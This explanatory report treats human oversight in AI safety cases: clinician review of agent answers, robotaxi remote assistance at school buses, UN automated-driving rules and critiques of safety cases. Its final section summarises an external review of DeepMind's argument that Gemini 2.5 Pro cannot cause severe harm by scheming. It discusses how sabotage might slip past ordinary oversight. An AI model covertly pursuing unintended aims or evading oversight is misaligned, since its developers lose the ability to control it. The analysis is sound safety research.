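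If nobody has measured how well people perform a task, analysts can at least vary the assumed rate to see how much the results depend on it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI flags possible errors in US food-assistance payments and human reviewers correct them. With AI-based review alone, 17 jurisdictions met the target if reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors flagged, and 21 did if reviewers corrected them all. Raising the AI's detection rate from 60% to 100% had the same effect. An agency that tested only its software would therefore leave out the reviewers' correction rate, which mattered just as much in the simulation.

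### How many trials are enough?

If 300 physicians each face one dangerous suggestion in a simulator and all of them reject it, the result supports a failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, but it does not show that physicians never fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%.

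A useful shortcut is that n trials without a failure support a rate below about 3 ÷ n.

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Most of the experiments on supervision would have been much too small to support such a claim even if every participant had done well.

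The trials must also be independent. If 30 physicians face ten suggestions each, the 300 results are not independent, because a physician who misunderstands the screen may fail all ten. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between results from the same person, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 107 independent ones, which is enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 2.8%.

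Estimating whether oversight breaks even is even harder. Suppose a hospital finds ten wrong overrides among 1,000 correct suggestions. The estimated rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the hospital cannot tell whether the true rate is above or below the 1.2% in the example. In ordinary service, where only 2% of outputs are wrong, the hospital would need about 15,000 cases to observe how staff respond to 300 wrong outputs. Someone would also have to establish independently which outputs were wrong.

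Bloomfield and colleagues describe statistical methods that need fewer trials if engineers already have good reason to trust the system. But the results apply only to the software version tested, and frequent updates can make it infeasible to test each version enough. Tests of human performance have the same problem, because a new screen or a large intake of new staff could change how often people fail.

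### When people and machines fail together

Multiplying two failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if the failures are independent. For example, if an AI misreads 2% of head scans and a radiologist working alone misreads 10%, both would be wrong in 0.2% of cases if their errors were independent, but there are several reasons to expect that they are not.

Some scans are difficult for both the radiologist and the AI. Suppose one scan in 11 is hard, and the radiologist misreads 60% of hard scans and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. If the AI misreads 2% of scans and half of its errors are on hard ones, both are wrong on about 0.65% of scans. That is more than three times the 0.2% estimate from multiplying their overall error rates.

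An AI and the person overseeing it may also rely on the same information. An outdated chart can mislead both the AI recommender and the physician. A remote assistant who views a school bus through the car's cameras may struggle with the same glare or obstruction as the software. Whaley and colleagues trace dependence between human errors to a mistaken picture of the situation that persists from one task to the next, and say that new information can break this dependence. This favours giving the person overseeing an AI a source that the AI does not use, such as a fresh blood pressure reading at the bedside.

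Finally, automation bias can lead a radiologist to overlook a bleed that they would have spotted without the AI.

The oversight formula can still be correct when errors are dependent, as long as d is measured on the AI's own errors under realistic conditions. If d is measured on artificial errors that are easier to spot than the AI's own, it will be too high, and oversight will look more valuable than it is.

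### READY: putting human review in the calculation

Organisations already rely heavily on people to judge AI work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test whether an AI agent and its reviewers together meet a stated target. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment.

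In their main example, an agent examines a patient's record and answers an audit question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. It also states its confidence. The organisation accepts answers above a chosen confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. The overall success rate is then:

success = share accepted × success rate of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of review

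One study ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases. It used half the cases to choose each system's threshold, then tested that fixed threshold on the other half. This split prevents an organisation from choosing the threshold that happens to look best on the test cases. A system qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval reached the target.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were right in 72.8% and 72.5% of the development cases. To reach the 76% target, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to when it was wrong. GLM-5.2 scored 76.2% on the test cases with 10.9% of its answers reviewed, but it failed to qualify because the lower estimate of its score was 72.5%, below the target.

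The method allows an organisation to measure how often reviewers are right, but in this example Chatrath and colleagues assumed a rate of 90% instead of measuring it. They state this assumption openly and calculate the lowest rate at which each system would still qualify. That rate was about 68% for Sonnet 5, 81% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna, so GPT-5.6-Luna would no longer qualify if reviewers did even slightly worse than assumed.

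These thresholds turn "a clinician will review doubtful cases" into a claim that a hospital can test. The test should use the cases that the AI would send for review, which Chatrath and colleagues warn may be harder than average. A clinician who is right about 90% of all audit questions might well fall below 89% on those where the AI was least confident.

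## Putting people into the safety case

A company that has measured how often its staff catch errors still has to show what this proves about the whole system. In a safety case, the measurement supports a claim about the staff, which supports a larger claim about safety, and either inference can be wrong. Published argument patterns help with part of this argument.

### Where SACE and BIG place people

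In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues split the top safety claim into one about operation inside the context in which developers designed the system to operate autonomously and one about operation outside it. People appear most clearly in the second claim, because the plan may be for a human operator to take control outside that context. A fallback user who takes the wheel at the end of a motorway would be an example.

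A remote assistant is harder to place. The car keeps driving itself while the assistant answers, and stopped school buses are an ordinary part of city traffic, so the exchange falls inside the operating context. For that half, the author argues that the system deals with every hazardous scenario by following a "safe operating concept", a specification of how it must operate. The author could write the assistant's duties into this specification, but the top-level pattern includes no claim that a person performs them well.

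*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider structure that is balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy. An integrated argument connects social and technical claims, as when researchers retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty for clinically dangerous choices. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, such as deriving requirements from hazards.

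The BIG argument has four parts. An ethics argument covers trade-offs and whether the people affected can accept them. A system argument, for which SACE provides the patterns, includes human oversight among the ways to control risk, alongside redundancy and monitoring. The third part covers AI models trained for a specific purpose, and the fourth covers general-purpose models. Habli and colleagues recognise that staff who don't feel safe disagreeing with an AI cannot oversee it well, but none of the four parts is specifically about the organisation.

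| People | Place in SACE | Place in BIG | Left to the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who takes control | Operation outside the autonomous context | A risk control in the system argument | Evidence that the operator can take over in time |
| Remote assistant | No separate claim in the top-level pattern | A risk control in the system argument | Claims about the questions, pictures and answers |
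| Passengers and other road users | Part of the operating context | People affected by trade-offs, in the ethics argument | How they behave in practice |
| The deployer's managers | Out of scope once the system is in service | Safety culture, as an established norm | Staffing, supervision and authority to stop |

An author can fill in every box of either pattern and still produce a safety case in which the remote assistant appears only as an assumption, though a general pattern could hardly include every job.

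### An argument for remote assistance at school buses

The following argument is for an invented robotaxi company, and Waymo's own safety case may look quite different. The argument's top claim is that remote assistance is acceptably safe for answering questions from driverless cars that meet a stopped school bus. The context for this claim is a list of cities and their bus laws, one version of the software, and a maximum number of cars per assistant. The company and its regulator have agreed how many illegal passes a year would be unacceptable.

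Five claims support the top claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the inference that links them. The last column shows how the Austin event would affect each claim if it had happened in the company's service. In that event, an assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past a bus with its stop arms out.

| Claim | Main evidence | Assumption | Defeater | After Austin |
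|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car asks the right question | Recorded encounters with buses, including those in which the car did not ask | The car can tell when it is unsure | One question covers two facts, so "No" is ambiguous | Undermined |
| The assistant can see enough | Trials on the real screen in glare, rain and darkness | Pictures in service are as good as those in the trials | A passing lorry hides the stop arm | Not known |
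| The answer is right often enough | Tests with a realistic queue, and double-checked answers from service | Test scenes are as hard as real ones | Errors cluster when assistants are busy | Weakened, though one error does not give a rate |
| The car rejects unsafe answers | Deliberately wrong answers, given in simulation and on a test track | The car has information that can contradict the answer | The car asked because it did not know | Undermined |
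| The organisation detects and corrects failures | Records that trace each violation to a tested remedy | The company learns of most violations | The remedy changes the software when the cause was a human answer | Undermined in January, disputed since |

#### The car asks the right question

In Austin, the car stopped and asked for help, so part of this claim held. The weak point was the two-part wording of its question. The company could instead offer four answers: a school bus with its signals on, a school bus with its signals off, another vehicle, and "cannot tell". The car would stay stopped if the answer was "cannot tell" or if no answer came.

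When a car is wrong about a bus but has high confidence, it sends no question, so even a perfect record of questions and answers would not reveal the error. To test for such errors, the company needs a record of buses that does not depend on the car registering uncertainty. If a school district has cameras on its buses, they would provide one.

#### The assistant can see enough

The Austin case leaves this claim open because investigators have not yet reported what the assistant could see. To help settle such cases, the company could show the saved pictures to ten rested assistants with no time limit. If most of them cannot identify the bus, the problem is the picture. If they all can, investigators should look at the time available, the queue and the wording.

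#### The answer is right often enough

A wrong "Yes" holds up traffic, while a wrong "No" can send a car past children, so the company has to count the two separately. The target is at most one wrong "No" in every 10,000 answers that assistants give about buses.

Whether one wrong clearance casts doubt on this target depends on how many such answers assistants have given. If they had given only 500, the chance of seeing even one wrong clearance would be about 5% if the target were being met, so the company should seriously doubt that it is. After 20,000 answers, it should expect two. Waymo has not published the number of answers, so outsiders cannot judge the Austin event this way.

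#### The car rejects unsafe answers

What happened in Austin weakens this claim most directly, because the car received an unsafe answer and acted on it. Better assistants would give fewer unsafe answers, but the car would be no better at rejecting them.

To support the claim again, engineers would have to give the car a basis for rejecting an assistant's answer. For example, it could refuse to pass a large yellow vehicle while its cameras detect flashing red lights, whatever the assistant replies. The car would then sometimes wait a long time behind vehicles that are not school buses. Engineers would also have to test the rule on scenes that the software had trouble interpreting, because rejecting wrong answers in easy scenes proves little.

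#### The organisation detects and corrects failures

The January event happened after Waymo's software remedy, which is strong evidence that the remedy had not worked by then. Waymo has reported no citations since March, which is some evidence that the remedy works, but it would be stronger with a count of the stopped buses its cars had encountered.

For the invented company, good evidence would include the time from each violation to a decision about it, and a test showing that the remedy would have prevented that violation.

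#### How the claims work together

Suppose the fleet meets 100,000 stopped school buses a year and asks for help at 10,000 of them. In this less optimistic example, assistants wrongly clear one car in 1,000, and the cars reject 90% of those clearances. At the other 90,000 buses, one car in 10,000 drives on without asking.

illegal passes after an answer = 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1

illegal passes without a question = 90,000 × 0.0001 = 9

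Perfect assistants would therefore prevent only one of the ten illegal passes. If the cars could not reject wrong answers, there would be 19 illegal passes, ten of them after an answer, and the assistants would matter much more. These numbers don't come from a real fleet, but a company that calculated its own numbers would know where to spend its money first.

The author also has to explain why these five claims are sufficient, a step that assurance specialists call a side warrant. At this step, a reviewer might notice that the argument doesn't cover a child who is still crossing after the bus has folded its stop arm away. The author would then have to add a claim or show where the case for the driving software covers this situation.

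### Dealing with a defeater

An author can respond to a defeater by changing the design, finding new evidence or narrowing the claim. If a passing lorry can hide the stop arm, the company might add the "cannot tell" answer and then test whether assistants use it. If they still guess, the company could stop using remote assistance on wide roads with heavy traffic.

Sometimes the doubt will remain. The author should then leave it visible in the safety case, with the name of the person who accepted it, rather than reword the claim to avoid it. For example, "Assistants are accurate on average" might still be true if assistants make most of their errors at busy times, but it would hide the risk to school buses, which run at those times.

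### Keeping the claims under test

Engineers use safety performance indicators to check whether a safety case still holds in service. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes, and leading indicators count precursors such as near misses. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises European Commission research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The researchers tested how well two measurements separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832.

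Both measurements would probably miss a car that passes a school bus on a clear road. Claims about people need their own indicators, such as these for the invented company.

| Claim | Indicator | What triggers a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right question | Cars on bus-camera video that passed illegally without asking | One case |
| Clear enough view | Share of saved pictures in which a second person cannot identify the bus | More than 2% in a month |
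| Right answer | Wrong clearances among double-checked answers, split by length of queue | A number set in advance |
| Rejection of unsafe answers | Wrong clearances on which a car acted | One case |
| Correction of failures | Time from a violation to a decision on whether to restrict the service | More than one day |

The number set in advance is a compromise. If the company expects an average of one wrong clearance a month among the answers it checks, chance alone will produce three or more in about 8% of months.

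| Wrong clearances in a month that trigger a revision | False alarms while the true rate stays at one a month | Average delay if the true rate rises to three a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About one a year | Under two months |
| 4 | About one every four years | About three months |

A false alarm costs some staff time, so the lower trigger looks better when children are at risk.

Some changes, such as new wording for the question or more cars per assistant, should trigger a revision before any indicator changes. The company also needs to decide in advance what its cars will do while a claim is in doubt, because if managers first discuss this after an incident, the cars will already be on the road. The safest rule is probably for the cars to wait until the bus has gone, without asking anyone.

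### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

#### Legal status

The UN forum voted in June 2026 on two sets of rules for automated driving, with the same technical requirements. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ. UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, which approve vehicle types before sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a non-binding template under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada.

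Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's members of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and take effect the same day, probably around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had suggested it would take effect roughly one month after the June vote.

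GTR No. 26 was formally established on 24 June. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), 12 parties voted for it, including the United States, China and the EU, and three abstained. Under the procedure in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party should now start the process of adopting all or part of it into national law, or explain in writing why it cannot. Canada's transport ministry, for example, would have to incorporate it into domestic requirements, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* by the law firm Bennett Jones.

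#### Requirements on users

According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish driving features that need a fallback user from those that don't. A feature that needs one must check that the user is ready before handing over control. If the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state. Manufacturers must also guard against foreseeable misuse and, as FIA notes, give users clear guidance on how the system works and its limits.

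The working group's draft guidance from April 2026 addresses how manufacturers test this. According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), test participants should have the range of skills and behaviour that a manufacturer can reasonably expect among real users, so testing only with engineers is not enough. The guidance also encourages manufacturers to explain how they chose the number of participants, which is close to what a statistician would ask for, but it creates no new obligations.

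Some governments already want stricter handovers. In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, with the European Transport Safety Council, proposed that a user must have responded appropriately to the handover before the system counts them as suitably engaged (GlobalAutoRegs). They also want the system to be able to take back control from a driver who is not driving safely. The crashes in Victor and colleagues' test-track study suggest that watching the road is not enough.

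#### Safety management and the safety case

Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a Japanese co-chair of the working group explained that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. An authority or designated assessor reviews the safety case and can run tests to check it. After deployment, manufacturers must report serious events quickly and wider trends periodically.

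Consumer Reports (2026) broadly supported the draft but argued that comparison with a hypothetical driver needs objective criteria. It also pointed out that American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and warned that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" without independent assessment. Most usefully for this topic, it asked for incident reports to include whether remote assistance was used and how many miles the system had driven. Regulators could then compare incidents across fleets of different sizes.

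#### Remote assistance

In May 2026 the working group listed remote assistance among the items that the first versions of the rules did not address (GlobalAutoRegs). The draft regulation refers to "remote" activities 19 times but defines only remote termination, which disables the automated driving feature (GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*).

Its terms "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" caused some confusion, and the group could not agree on definitions. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines both as help with a tactical decision while the system performs the entire driving task. On this reading, if a person gave the system a wrong answer about a school bus, the manufacturer could not easily argue that the person was driving. The system would still be the driver, with a duty to obey traffic law, so its safety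 case would have to cover the advice it accepts.

In October Britain proposed that the group agree on four categories: remote termination, fleet management, remote assistance and remote driving. It also suggested possible new requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support fails to arrive. The group has a mandate for three more years. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on remote assistance. For now, a company that wants to deploy robotaxis must decide for itself what evidence about its remote assistants is good enough, and persuade an assessor if there is one.

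### Do safety cases work?

#### The paperwork objection

A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case missed the key dangers and left many hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they ended up documenting what they already believed.

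A robotaxi company could make the same mistake if an excellent overall crash record persuaded its staff that the school-bus argument was a formality.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces keep safety cases but make them shorter, written by people who know the system and easy for its operators to understand. Habli and colleagues similarly regard the safety case as a way of thinking about risk, and the written report as only a record of it. This is a good but incomplete reply, because an outside assessor usually sees the report and has to infer the thinking. In the school-bus argument, the assessor could ask when the company last withdrew a claim and what it did with its cars that day.

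#### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson raised a deeper objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so Leveson would have them look for ways it is unsafe instead.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the critics' points, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Safety cases are also compatible with Leveson's own method, STPA, because an author can use it to find hazards and then argue about each one. Defeaters help too if the person responsible for writing them is not the safety case's author and has no launch date to meet. They don't help if the author lists only those that are easy to answer.

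#### Thin evidence

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, found little serious research into whether the effort spent on them would do more good elsewhere. The main review of the effectiveness of safety cases relied on interviews and on literature that contained few systematic studies. Success stories from large projects amounted to "little more than detailed anecdotes". The three researchers warn that the field risks a crisis of legitimacy.

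They also offer a partial defence of safety cases. Researchers have not shown that most other safety activities work either, because no company will build the same system twice under different rules. The useful comparison is therefore with an alternative such as detailed, prescriptive standards. For human performance, a regulator might cap the number of cars per assistant. Inspectors could check this in minutes, but a cap that suits one company's software could be wasteful or dangerous with another's. A sensible regime might combine a few such limits with a safety case for everything else.

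A smaller question, whether writing defeaters helps reviewers find faults, is easier to test. Researchers could plant known faults in a safety case, such as an assistant test conducted with no queue, and give it to two groups of reviewers. One group would write defeaters for each claim, and the other would read the case as usual. Comparing how many planted faults each group found would show whether the method helps reviewers, though not whether it prevents accidents.

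#### An external review of a DeepMind safety case

Developers of general-purpose AI have also begun to write safety cases. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

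Six outside reviewers examined DeepMind's safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm rested on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind cited threat modelling and examples in support. The reviewers found neither in DeepMind's paper, only a short passage arguing that ordinary oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.

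They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases a single change got past ordinary controls without anyone needing to hide it.

CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion cost threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, while DeepMind's premise mainly concerned deliberate sabotage. Still, a malicious employee or model could presumably use the same route as a careless one, so the premise needs much better evidence than it had.

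The reviewers also could not tell which staff would use the model, for what work or under what oversight. "Internal deployment" might have meant one research group or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The case relied heavily on tests of the model's behaviour, and DeepMind had not published the hazard analyses and safety requirements that would normally accompany such tests. DeepMind also did not state what observations would invalidate the case, although developers were deliberately improving some of the capabilities that the case assumed to be weak.

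The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and releasing its tests, but they were unsure whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. Their review took only about four months of one person's time, with little help from the company, and found an unsupported premise about human oversight at the centre of the argument. To review a robotaxi company's claims about its assistants as thoroughly, outsiders would need the wording of the questions, the saved pictures and the logs of answers, which only the company can supply.
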